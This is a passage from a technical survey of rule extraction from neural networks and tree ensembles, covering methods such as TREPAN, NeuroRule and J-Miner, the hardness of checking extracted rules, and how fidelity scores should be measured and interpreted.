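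*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) restricts the weights instead of the number of inputs. In Łukasiewicz logic, a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "x AND y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1), and "x OR y" has the value min(1, x + y). A neuron that adds two inputs and limits the result to the range 0 to 1 therefore computes OR if its bias is 0 and AND if its bias is −1. A weight of −1, with a matching change in the bias, negates an input. If training pushes all the weights to −1, 0 or 1 and the biases to suitable values, we can read a formula from the network. For yes/no inputs, this is an ordinary Boolean formula.

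In practice, the restriction seems to reduce accuracy a lot. Leandro compared three training methods on six data sets with up to 111 features, and the best method for each data set had a mean accuracy between 60% and 71%. When a neuron matches no logical connective, the procedure substitutes the closest formula it can find, so the result is approximate. According to the paper, only one run produced a formula that was exact throughout. That formula used only two features and had 97.2% accuracy on MONK-3, an artificial benchmark.

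Leandro also presents a five-feature formula for heart disease with 85% accuracy. But the paper reports that the training method behind it had an accuracy of 60.0% in each of ten runs on the same data. These figures contradict each other unless the formula came from a separate run.

### Nine questions about a classifier

An exact formula does not make every question about the classifier easy. Audemard and colleagues define nine questions that someone might want to ask, and use the hollyhock classifier to illustrate them. (Its features are deciduous foliage, heart-shaped leaves, large flowers and a light green stem, in that order.)

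| Question | Answer for the hollyhock classifier |
|---|---|
| How few true features can an input keep without changing its class? | 1111 can be reduced to 1100 |
| Which feature values guarantee the decision? | For 1111, D AND H |
| What is the closest input with the other answer? | For 1111, one answer is 0111 |
| How many inputs are in a class? | 11 are not hollyhocks |
| Which inputs are in a class? | 0111 is one that is not a hollyhock |
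| Does every member of a class have a certain feature? | All hollyhocks have D |
| Is a feature irrelevant to a class? | None is irrelevant to hollyhocks |
| Does making a feature true always preserve a yes? | Yes, for all four features |
| How far from a typical member is the most distant one? | Two features, starting from 1111 |

For decision trees, all nine questions are tractable, which means that the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the tree. Where the answer is a long list, this limit applies to the wait for each item. For DNFs, rule lists, forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network, none of the nine is tractable unless P = NP, which would mean that fast methods exist for a huge class of problems that seem to have none.

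Trees make these questions easy to answer because each input reaches exactly one leaf. To count the hollyhocks, we add up the inputs at the positive leaves, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. To find the closest input of the other class, we compare our input with the path to each leaf of that class and choose the path with the fewest mismatches.

A DNF lists only the positive class, and its terms can overlap. To find a negative input, we have to make every term false at once. This is the satisfiability problem (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given CNF true. SAT is the standard example of an NP-hard problem, and many of the other questions involve solving it. For instance, to confirm that certain feature values guarantee a positive classification, we have to rule out every negative input with those values.

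A score of zero out of nine still makes DNFs look worse than they are. Audemard and colleagues count a question as tractable only if it is easy for both classes. Finding a positive input of a DNF is easy, since any input that satisfies one term will do, but the question counts as intractable because finding a negative input can be hard. The comparison also ignores differences in size. The fraud filter with 20 pairs has a DNF of 20 terms, while any tree for it has more than a million leaves, so a method that takes little time per leaf may still be slow.

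Decision diagrams are a useful compromise. With a good variable order, the same filter needs only 40 nodes, and we can still count the inputs in a class, or find how many input flips would change a decision, in time proportional to the diagram's size. Compiling a network is therefore worthwhile even if nobody reads the diagram.

### Checking rules against a network

Many extraction methods do not guarantee that their rules are correct. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) studies the problem of checking them afterwards, for rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output has this property", which must hold for every input. Wurm proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and for networks of binary threshold neurons. A single input can refute a false rule, but no known method quickly confirms every true one.

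For ReLU networks, the proof turns a SAT problem into a network whose output can reach 1 on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the problem has a solution. Checking the rule "for inputs between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1" therefore settles whether a solution exists, so a method that could always check this rule quickly could also solve SAT quickly.

Wurm's proof that rules are hard to check against binary networks puts the SAT problem into the rule's condition and makes the conclusion always false. The rule then holds only if no input meets the condition, whatever the network does. The proof does not apply to a rule whose condition is a single term, because it is easy to see whether a term can be true. But simple rules can also be hard to check, because a binary network can compute any Boolean formula, and the rule "the answer is always no" holds only if that formula has no solution.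 Forests have the same difficulty. Vidal and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard.

Wurm also shows that no finite set of such rules can fully determine the numeric output of a ReLU network, unless that output is constant. There is always a small region where we can rearrange the outputs slightly without breaking any rule. This limit doesn't apply to yes/no decisions over binary features, because a truth table can list the decision for every input.

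These hardness results concern the worst case, and solvers often do much better on the networks people train in practice. We can check whether a decision can change within k flips by writing the network and the limit on flips as one CNF and giving it to a SAT solver. Any solution is an input with a different answer, and a proof that there is no solution means that no change of up to k flips alters the decision. Shi and colleagues expect this approach to scale better than compilation because it needs only one solution.

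Counting the inputs that behave in a certain way is harder than finding one, but a diagram can make counting faster. When Zhang and colleagues counted the misclassified images within a region, their diagram-based tool was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than a SAT-based method that only estimates the number.

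## How do extraction methods find approximate rules, and how close do they come?

Exact conversion works for small or specially built models. For most other networks, people use rules that agree with the model on most inputs. Some methods read the network's weights and translate each neuron into a rule. Others fit rules to the network's outputs on many inputs, without using the weights. *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Liu, Melkman and Akutsu, 2020) explains that the literature calls the first kind decompositional and the second pedagogical.

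### Reading the weights

The obvious way to describe a neuron that works as a threshold function is to list every minimal combination of inputs whose weights reach the threshold and write each one as an AND. Liu and colleagues give the example of a neuron with weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 and a threshold of 0.8. Any two inputs are enough to switch it on, so an older algorithm outputs ten terms, one for each pair, while their algorithm outputs "at least 2 of 5".

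Ten terms are still readable, but the same approach gives 352,716 terms for a neuron that computes the majority of 21 inputs. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik report from their earlier work that methods limited to AND rules typically produce rule sets far too complex to understand.

In 1993, Towell and Shavlik published a method that writes m-of-n rules instead. They designed it for networks whose initial weights encode rules written by experts, which training then adjusts. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

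1. Group the incoming weights that have similar values.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete any group that can never affect whether the neuron switches on.
4. Keep the new weights fixed and retrain the thresholds.
5. Write down how many inputs from each group the neuron needs, and simplify the result.

Another neuron from Liu and colleagues shows why the grouping helps. Its weights are 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1, and its threshold is 29. The first six weights form a group with an average of about 10.7. At that average, three of them total 32, which is above the threshold, while two of them plus the small weight total only 22.3. The small weight therefore never matters, and the rule is "at least 3 of the first 6". The original weights give the same rule, so the grouping changes no decisions here.

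Liu and colleagues' algorithm does not find this rule. It tests whether the k smallest weights reach the threshold while the k − 1 largest do not. If a neuron passes this test for some k, it is a k-of-n rule over all its inputs. The stray seventh weight makes the test fail for every k, so the algorithm returns a nested formula with 34 literals instead. That formula is exact, whereas averaging can change decisions if the weights in a group differ too much.

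Combining the rules for individual neurons is harder. A rule for an output neuron refers to hidden neurons, and substituting their rules into it can produce an enormous formula. Rounding errors in one layer also carry over into the next. The translation assumes that each hidden neuron is roughly on or off, which training does not guarantee.

*Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) describes a compromise that examines very little of the network. A fixed layer in front of the network rounds each input to one of a limited number of values, so the network's answer can change only at known cut-offs, however many layers follow. To explain one decision, the algorithm builds a rule by adding conditions at these cut-offs one by one, each time choosing the condition that most improves agreement with the network on the training data. It then builds a global rule set from such rules.

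### Querying the network

Craven and Shavlik's method, TREPAN, dates from 1995 and does not use the network's weights. It grows a decision tree much as a standard algorithm would. Standard algorithms run short of data near the leaves, where only a few training examples remain, but TREPAN can generate as many more as it needs and use the network to label them.

In Craven and Shavlik's method, a component called the oracle answers queries. A query can be a complete input or only a list of constraints, such as "over 60 and has chest pain". Given only constraints, the oracle draws random values for the remaining features and returns the network's decision. It draws each feature's value separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data, so it may combine individually realistic values into an unrealistic input.

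The tree grows first where it has the most fidelity to gain. TREPAN gives each unexpanded node n the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.04. One that receives only 10% but has 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

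Each node in a TREPAN tree can use an m-of-n test, which passes when at least m of its n conditions are true. The search starts from the best single condition and repeatedly tries to add another, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. For example, "A or B" can become "at least 2 of A, B and C". TREPAN considers at least 1,000 examples, real or generated, before choosing a test. It also restricts the reuse of features along a path, because otherwise the oracle might have to solve a hard satisfiability problem to find an input that reaches the node.

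TREPAN makes a node a leaf once queries to the network show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of the inputs that reach the node get the same answer. If every query returns the same answer, 59 queries are enough. TREPAN also stops growing the tree at 15 tests to keep it readable.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the data's own labels. The networks had one hidden layer with at most 40 units.

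| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

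The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four data sets, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. They also had fewer tests, but an m-of-n test takes longer to read. If every condition inside the tests is counted, TREPAN's tree is larger than C4.5's for heart disease (20.8 conditions compared with 17.5) but much smaller for protein coding (36 compared with 155).

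The promoter result is odd, because the tree agrees with the correct labels more often than with the network it is meant to copy. The tree and the network disagree on 14.3% of cases, and because there are only two classes, exactly one of them is right in each of these. The network is 3 points more accurate overall, so the disagreements must consist of about 8.7% of all cases where the network is right and about 5.7% where the tree is right. The network is wrong on 9.4% of all cases, so the tree reproduces fewer than half of its errors.

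These are old results on small networks, but the approach is still in use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN among the early examples of surrogate models, which are readable models trained to stand in for an opaque one. However, *Fidex and FidexGlo* describes the accuracy and fidelity of plain trees fitted to deep networks as generally unsatisfactory.

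### Evolving rules to match a network

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) also treats the network as a black box, but searches for rules by simulated evolution. Each candidate is a complete rule set whose rules are ANDs of conditions, and a condition can compare a feature with a number or with another feature. When several rules apply, each adds its coefficient to the total for its class, and the class with the highest total is chosen. A default rule applies when no other rule does. The result is therefore a weighted vote over terms rather than a DNF.

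The search keeps a population of 100 rule sets for 200 generations. It scores each one by the share of inputs on which it gives the network's answer, ignoring the data set's labels. The search exchanges or merges rules between high-scoring rule sets, and makes random mutations that change a cut-off, add a condition or delete a rule. It discards mutations that create contradictions, such as "age below 20 and age above 30". A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions, and keeps a range of rule sets with different balances between size and agreement with the network.

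Kodavanti and colleagues trained the target networks, which had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of each of three medical data sets. The remaining cases, which have extreme values, served as unfamiliar inputs. As a baseline, they evolved rules directly from the true labels with EVOTER, the system that NeuroRule builds on. The table shows accuracy on the true labels, averaged over ten runs, for the version that ignores size.

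| Data set and share used | Network, familiar | NeuroRule, familiar | Network, unfamiliar | NeuroRule, unfamiliar | EVOTER, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% | 89.2% |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 88.7% | 93.8% | 90.8% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5% | 89.9% | 98.7% | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| Heart disease, 80% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 84.2% |
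| Heart disease, 90% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Heart disease, 95% | 90.2% | 88.6% | 71.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 67.9% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 68.8% |
| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 70.5% |

On familiar data, the rules level off an average of two points below the network. They score higher than the network in seven of nine comparisons on unfamiliar data, by about five points on average. The biggest exception, breast cancer at 95%, involves only about 28 patients (the outer 5% of a data set of 569), so each patient changes the score by 3.5 points.

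### When the copy beats the original

The rules that Kodavanti and colleagues extracted classify unfamiliar data well but imitate the network poorly, although the paper presents these results as a success. The network is right on 75.9% of the unfamiliar breast cancer cases and the rules on 90.9%, so the two must disagree on at least 15% of them. They could disagree on as many as 33% if they never make the same mistake. The paper does not directly report the fidelity of the rules on these cases, but these figures put it between 67% and 85%.

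A hospital choosing between the two models might reasonably prefer the rules. But if the hospital already uses the network and wants to know how it classifies unusual patients, the rules would be misleading where the network makes mistakes, because they often give the right answer instead of the network's.

Most of the rules' advantage over the network does not seem to come from copying it. EVOTER's rules, which never used the network's answers, beat the network on unfamiliar data by about 3.4 points on average, compared with 4.9 for NeuroRule's rules, which copy it. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out errors in the labels, which would explain the extra point and a half, although they did not test this separately.

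Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They evolved rules from random inputs labeled by the network, as one might if the original training data were unavailable. Random inputs cover unusual combinations much more thoroughly than the training data does, so the rules had to match the network there too. The rules' accuracy on the true labels fell in 17 of 18 comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The researchers attribute this to the rules copying the network's mistakes where it had little training data and was unreliable.

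The experiment on size is more encouraging. Rewarding short rule sets cut the average number of conditions from between 39 and 197 to between 1.5 and 14, with almost no change in average accuracy. For breast cancer at 80%, the network got every familiar test case right, so the rules' accuracy on those cases is also their fidelity. It was 94.7% with either about 39 conditions or 1.5, so many of the conditions in the longer rule sets evidently did nothing useful.

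### Selecting rules from a forest

A random forest already consists of rules, one for each leaf of each tree, so an extraction method can select from them instead of inventing new ones. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, do this with integer programming, a standard technique for optimising over yes/no choices. A variable z_j is 1 if rule j is in the final list and 0 if it is not. The solver maximises

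½ Σ_j φ_j z_j − ½ Σ_j ξ_j z_j

where ξ_j is based on the number of training examples that rule j misclassifies, and φ_j measures how many of its tests also occur in the forest's other rules. The method scales both to the same range. Every training example must match exactly one selected rule, and the user sets a maximum number of rules.

This formula contains no term for fidelity. The errors in ξ_j are measured against the true labels, so the forest influences the result only by supplying the candidate rules and through φ_j. If a new input matches several rules, Bonasera and Carrizosa use the one that covers the most training data, and if it matches none, they predict the most common class. They point out that such cases could instead be passed back to the forest. The 2026 survey of combinatorial methods describes hybrid models of this kind, in which rules handle part of the input space and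 the opaque model handles the rest.

In Bonasera and Carrizosa's classification experiments, each forest had 500 trees of depth 2, which can contain up to 2,000 rules, and each method could keep at most four of them. On average over 14 data sets, their rule lists agreed with the forest on 89.3% of test cases. RuleFit, which gives each selected rule a weight, reached 90.3%. SIRUS, which keeps rules that recur often across the forest, reached 94.6%. NodeHarvest, which combines weighted tree nodes, reached 82.1%.

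SIRUS has an advantage in this comparison because each of its rules has an "else" part that also contributes to the answer. Bonasera and Carrizosa acknowledge that one such rule could count as two of theirs.

They also measured how much of the forest's structure the rules preserve. Their own lists shared at least one test with 35.5% of the trees, compared with 6.4% for SIRUS. So SIRUS's rules, which best reproduced the forest's decisions, had little in common with its trees. Part of this gap may be an artifact, because SIRUS restricts cut-offs to a few quantiles of each feature and the measure seems to count only exact matches.

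### Rules for text classifiers

Individual words are often poor features for rules about text. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead take features from inside the classifier. They mainly study language models with 0.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for tasks such as spotting spam, toxic comments or sarcasm. A mathematical "lens" translates the model's internal state at each position in the text into the vocabulary words it most resembles. The feature "hate" is true if that word is among the top translations at any position. The method leaves out words that name the classes.

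For each word, J-Miner compares how often the word's feature is true when the classifier outputs "yes" and when it outputs "no". It keeps the words with the largest differences, then fits either a Boolean formula with at most five literals or a weighted sum of up to 16 features. On the input "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the features "amazing", "bad" and "worse" are all true. The formula for positive sentiment requires "bad" and "worse" to be false, so it correctly predicts the classifier's output, "negative".

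Across six yes/no tasks, a single internal feature reproduces 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on average, and 16 features reproduce 88.8%. The five-literal formulas average 86.0%, and rules based on 16 words average 71.7%. On the five tasks with enough usable words, one internal feature reproduces 80.4% of decisions, compared with 74.6% for 32 words.

These features are harder to interpret than they look, because a feature's word appears in the text fewer than 10% of the times the feature is true. Nobody can therefore check the rule by looking for the word. The labels aren't arbitrary, though. When Gao and colleagues deleted the text behind the most influential feature, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than after random deletions.

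Running the rule also requires access to the classifier's internals. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller model to predict the 16 features from the text. When they added a training objective that rewarded matching the classifier's decision, fidelity rose to 93.3%, even though the small model predicted all 16 features correctly on only 17% of inputs. Its errors mostly pushed the score towards the classifier's answer. The rule was unchanged, but its inputs no longer recorded what happened inside the classifier.

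Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, extract rules from Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two language models that detect harmful content. Their method, GloVE, queries the model and describes its decisions in terms of concepts. It works in four steps:

1. For each prompt, another language model suggests concepts that count for and against the decision.
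2. A standard explanation tool finds the words that most affected the decision, and the method drops concepts that these words do not support.
3. The method merges similar concepts from different prompts under a common label, and checks that the original concepts imply the label.
4. It writes rules of the form "harmful if this concept is present, despite these others".

For example, Granite Guardian or a similar model might flag a question about cutting the heads off fish. The explanation would be "harmful because of cutting off heads, despite the culinary context".

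GloVE's fidelity to Granite Guardian averages about 85% over seven data sets, compared with 52% for GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from words. For Llama Guard, GloVE averages 78% and GELPE 80%. But some of these data sets, such as SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful prompts, so a rule that labels every prompt harmful would score well on them. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous, GloVE reaches 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for Llama Guard.

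GloVE's rules did little to help people predict the model's decisions either. In a study with 18 participants, those who saw GloVE's rules predicted 60% of the decisions correctly, and those who saw GELPE's rules predicted 58%.

### Fidelity against the number of rules

This comparison uses papers that report both how closely the rules match the model and how large the rules are. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), also included here, extracts rules from graph classifiers, which label items such as research papers using their links to other items. It compares its own method, AXSGC, with an earlier one, LogicXGNN, on the same classifiers. The NeuroRule figures are those calculated above, and the NN2Rules figures are for the pruned lists from networks with nine hidden neurons.

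| Method | Target model and data | Size of the rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | Small network, heart disease | 11.8 tests | 94.1% |
| TREPAN | Small network, DNA promoters | 9.2 tests | 85.7% |
| TREPAN | Small network, protein coding | 10.0 tests | 92.4% |
| TREPAN | Small network, voting | 11.2 tests | 95.9% |
| NN2Rules | Very small networks, four data sets | 134 to 553 rules | 94.5% to 99.2% |
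| NeuroRule | Small network, breast cancer | 1.5 conditions | 94.7% |
| NeuroRule | Same | 38.6 conditions | 94.7% |
| Integer programming | Forests, average of 14 data sets | 4.0 rules | 89.3% |
| RuleFit | Same | 3.2 rules | 90.3% |
| SIRUS | Same | 3.6 rules | 94.6% |
| NodeHarvest | Same | 2.5 rules | 82.1% |
| AXSGC | Graph classifier, Cora | 77 rules | 90.7% |
| LogicXGNN | Same | 318 rules | 78.6% |
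| AXSGC | Graph classifier, PubMed | 31 rules | 99.9% |
| LogicXGNN | Same | 153 rules | 69.7% |
| J-Miner | Text classifiers, average of six tasks | 1 feature | 76.7% |
| J-Miner | Same | At most 5 literals | 86.0% |
| J-Miner | Same | 16 weighted features | 88.8% |

Across methods, larger rule sets are not more faithful to the classifier. On PubMed, AXSGC uses a fifth as many rules as LogicXGNN, but its agreement with the classifier is 30 percentage points higher. When the method and classifier stay the same, larger rule sets more clearly improve agreement, but with diminishing returns. Always giving the more common answer would match J-Miner's text classifiers on about 54% of inputs. Using one feature halves the disagreement that this baseline leaves, and halving it again takes 15 more features.

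The methods can't be ranked fairly from this table because only rows with the same target model are comparable, and even those may count rules differently. A "test" in TREPAN can contain several conditions, a SIRUS rule has an "else" part, and a J-Miner feature depends on a language model's internal state. The targets range from nine hidden neurons to 0.8 billion parameters. Most rows also omit the baseline, which is how often the model gives its most common answer.

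Low fidelity alone doesn't show whether the features fail to separate the inputs, the size limit is too tight, or the search missed a better rule. For very small rules, Gao and colleagues could rule out a bad search by trying every pair of candidate features. The pairs that did best on the fitting data reached 82.1% on test data, compared with 81.1% for J-Miner's choices, so a better search would gain only about one percentage point.

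The exhaustive search also gives exact minimum sizes for three real classifiers, which the total-influence test cannot do. A weighted sum of these features needs one feature to match 90% of decisions on the fitting data for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. For sentiment, film reviews and sarcasm, no two features are enough. For sarcasm, even 16 features reach only 75.0% fidelity on test data. A small text model trained directly on the sarcasm classifier's answers reaches 90.2%, so the classifier's decisions are predictable from the text but not from those 16 features.

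## What does a fidelity score show, and what does it miss?

Fidelity scores usually come as a single percentage, but fidelity has no definite value until somebody specifies which inputs count and how often. For an input x from a stated distribution,

fidelity = Pr( rules(x) = model(x) )

Accuracy compares the rules with the correct answer instead:

accuracy = Pr( rules(x) = correct answer for x )

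As with NeuroRule's medical rules, the accuracies of the model and the rules give only a range for fidelity. Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, trained a neural network to predict whether a molecule blocks an enzyme that helps the body process drugs. The network was 76.4% accurate and a decision tree trained to copy it was 71.8% accurate, so the fidelity could be from 48.2% to 95.4%.

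Researchers use the word "fidelity" for different measures. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their metrics into 41 groups and found no agreed standard. In *ExplainReduce* (2025), fidelity is a loss, so lower is better. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) sets fidelity to 0 for any input that a method cannot explain. If a method explains 80% of inputs and matches the model on 95% of the ones it explains, it scores 76% under this rule, but 95% if unexplained inputs are left out.

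### Copying mistakes or correcting them

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, points out that rules often cannot have both high fidelity and high accuracy. When the network gets a test case wrong, rules can match its answer only by being wrong too, which lowers their accuracy. If the network is wrong on 10% of cases, perfectly accurate rules have a fidelity of at most 90%.

Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and argues that it comes from confusing two goals: replacing the network with a readable classifier, for which fidelity doesn't matter, and understanding the network, for which accuracy doesn't matter. Someone with the second goal should even be disappointed if the rules are more accurate than the network, because such rules hide its mistakes, as NeuroRule's did on unfamiliar patients. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, agrees and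 sees no coherent compromise between the two goals.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, adds that a close copy of a network can lose what made the network more accurate than a simpler model. In the experiment, a network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, meaning that its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in costs. A linear model fitted to the same data reached 0.78. A second linear model, fitted to the network's outputs, matched those outputs with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the real costs with an R² of only 0.67.

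The first linear model was fitted to the real costs, so it should be close to their best linear predictor, and the copy could hardly have done better. But the drop is suspiciously large. The two linear models differ by 0.11 in R², while the network leaves only 0.13 of the variation unexplained. If both linear models were the best possible fits, a linear correction to the network would raise its R² to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical bills. The copy was probably not the best linear copy of the network, so the experiment likely exaggerates the loss.

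### When the model rarely says yes

Suppose a model flags 10,000 of a million inputs. The rule "never flag" agrees with the model on the other 990,000, so its fidelity is 99%, although it reproduces none of the model's flags. The table compares this rule with three others. Rule set A flags 8,000 of the inputs the model flags and 8,000 the model doesn't, while rule set B flags 8,000 of the inputs the model flags and only 2,000 the model doesn't.

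| Rules | Fidelity | Agreement on flagged inputs | Agreement on other inputs | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 99.0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Flag 1% at random | 98.0% | 1% | 99.0% | 0 |
| Rule set A | 99.0% | 80% | 99.2% | 0.61 |
| Rule set B | 99.6% | 80% | 99.8% | 0.80 |

Fidelity cannot distinguish rule set A from a rule that does nothing, but agreement on flagged inputs can. Kappa combines both classes in one number by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

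κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Rule set A flags 1.6% of inputs and the model flags 1%. If they flagged inputs independently of each other, they would agree on 0.01 × 0.016 + 0.99 × 0.984 = 97.43% of inputs. They actually agree on 99%, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.9743) / (1 − 0.9743) = 0.61.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, compares the rules with an explicit alternative instead of with chance. For yes/no decisions, Burger's formula becomes

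skill = 1 − (disagreement of the rules) / (disagreement of the reference)

With "never flag" as the reference, rule set B has a skill of 0.6 and rule set A has a skill of zero. Kappa and skill differ so much for A because skill counts missed and unnecessary flags equally, and A makes 10,000 errors, exactly as many as "never flag". If a missed flag is much worse than an unnecessary one, A is clearly better than "never flag".

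Kappa depends on how common flags are. If the model flagged half of all inputs and rule set A kept the same agreement on each class, the rule set's kappa would rise from 0.61 to 0.79. The two per-class figures are therefore easier to compare between data sets than kappa.

Some researchers report more than overall agreement. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) treats the model's decisions as the correct answers and reports precision (the share of the rules' positive answers that match the model), recall (the share of the model's positive answers that the rules reproduce) and their harmonic mean, F1. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) suggests a similar score for models that give one answer much more often than the other. Rule set A has an F1 of 0.62, while "never flag" has zero.

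### How many inputs to test

Most fidelity scores are estimates from a sample. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is large enough whatever the true fidelity is:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and 1 − δ is the confidence level. To estimate fidelity to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, we need ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 inputs. Halving the margin requires four times as many inputs. If we already know that fidelity is close to 95%, about 1,800 inputs are enough, because scores near 100% vary less from sample to sample.

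A small test set gives an imprecise estimate of fidelity. If the rules match the model on 95 of 100 inputs, the 95% confidence interval for fidelity runs from 88.7% to 98.4%.

Even a perfect score on a sample doesn't show that the rules are exact. If the rules disagree with the model on a fraction p of inputs, a random sample of 3,000 contains no disagreement with probability (1 − p)^3000. This is 5% when p is about 0.1%. So after 3,000 matches in a row, the rules could still plausibly disagree with the model on one input in a thousand. Lowering this limit to one in a million would take about three million matches.

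Fidelity on rare decisions should be measured on a separate sample. If a model flags 1% of inputs, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 flagged ones. If the rules also flag 24 of these, the confidence interval for agreement on flagged inputs runs from 61% to 92%. Running the model on more inputs until it has flagged 1,000, then testing the rules on those, reduces the margin of error to about 2.5 points. Overall fidelity is then 0.01 times the agreement on flagged inputs plus 0.99 times the agreement on the others.

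These figures assume that nobody used the sample to choose the rules. If someone tests 50 rule sets on the same inputs and reports the best score, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 38,000 inputs instead of 18,400 for the same guarantee.

### Which inputs to test

A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong inputs. Suppose a model flags a payment when the account is new and the card is foreign, and the extracted rule is "flag if the account is new". The model and the rule disagree only on payments from new accounts with domestic cards, so fidelity depends on how common those are. In the table, the synthetic neighbours are copies of a flagged payment in which each feature has a 10% chance of changing. The shifted data come from the period after an advertising campaign brought in many new domestic customers.

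| Inputs | Share of new accounts | Domestic cards among new accounts | Fidelity of the rule | Fidelity of the best constant answer | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | 4% | 10% | 99.6% | 96.4% | 0.89 |
| Synthetic neighbours | 90% | 10% | 91% | 81% | 0.53 |
| Uniform over all inputs | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Shifted data | 30% | 50% | 85% | 85% | 0 |

The rule matches the model very closely on the test data, but after the campaign it matches no better than a rule that never flags anything, even though neither the rule nor the model has changed.

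Burger measured a similar effect with local surrogates, which are simple models fitted to the target model's behaviour near one input. The target was a small neural network with two numeric inputs. For each of 50 points close to its decision boundary, Burger fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random points around that point and tested the surrogate on 4,500 others. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 overall but 0.109 close to the chosen point, where the surrogate was supposed to explain the decision. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the average. Skill relative to a constant prediction was 0.74 overall and 0.26 close to the point.

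Synthetic inputs can also be impossible. When Burger added random noise to five numeric features in the Adult income data, about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical constraint, mostly by having negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between features did not help, but sampling from similar real people produced no such records. Impossible inputs can be useful for testing how a model works, but if the rules and the classifier agree on them, that is weak evidence that they agree on real people.

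Eshbaugh's housing experiment shows that fidelity can stay the same while accuracy changes. A linear model copied a network trained to predict house prices in middle-income areas. The R² between the copy and the network was about 0.65 in both middle-income and high-income areas, but the copy predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the high-income ones. In low-income areas, that R² fell to 0.29.

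If rules replace the model, their decisions can change which inputs they receive. Bewley describes decision trees that copied programs for driving a simulated car. The largest trees matched more than 99.9% of decisions on unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A small steering error puts the car somewhere the original program would not have taken it, and the test data may contain few such situations. Even if each decision has only an independent 0.1% chance of differing from the original, 63% of drives with 1,000 decisions contain at least one difference.

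### Where the disagreements fall

An overall score also doesn't show which inputs the rules get wrong. Johansson and colleagues therefore estimate fidelity separately for each leaf of an extracted tree. They set aside a third of the training data to check how often the network gives the leaf's answer. For a new input, they calculate this rate twice, once assuming the network agrees with the leaf and once assuming it doesn't, and use the two results as the ends of an interval.

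In a simplified version that treats every leaf separately, a leaf with four matches out of four gets an interval from 80% to 100%, while one with 99 out of 99 gets 99% to 100%. A reader can see which leaves describe the network well and which rest on too little data. The full method can combine neighbouring leaves to improve the estimates.

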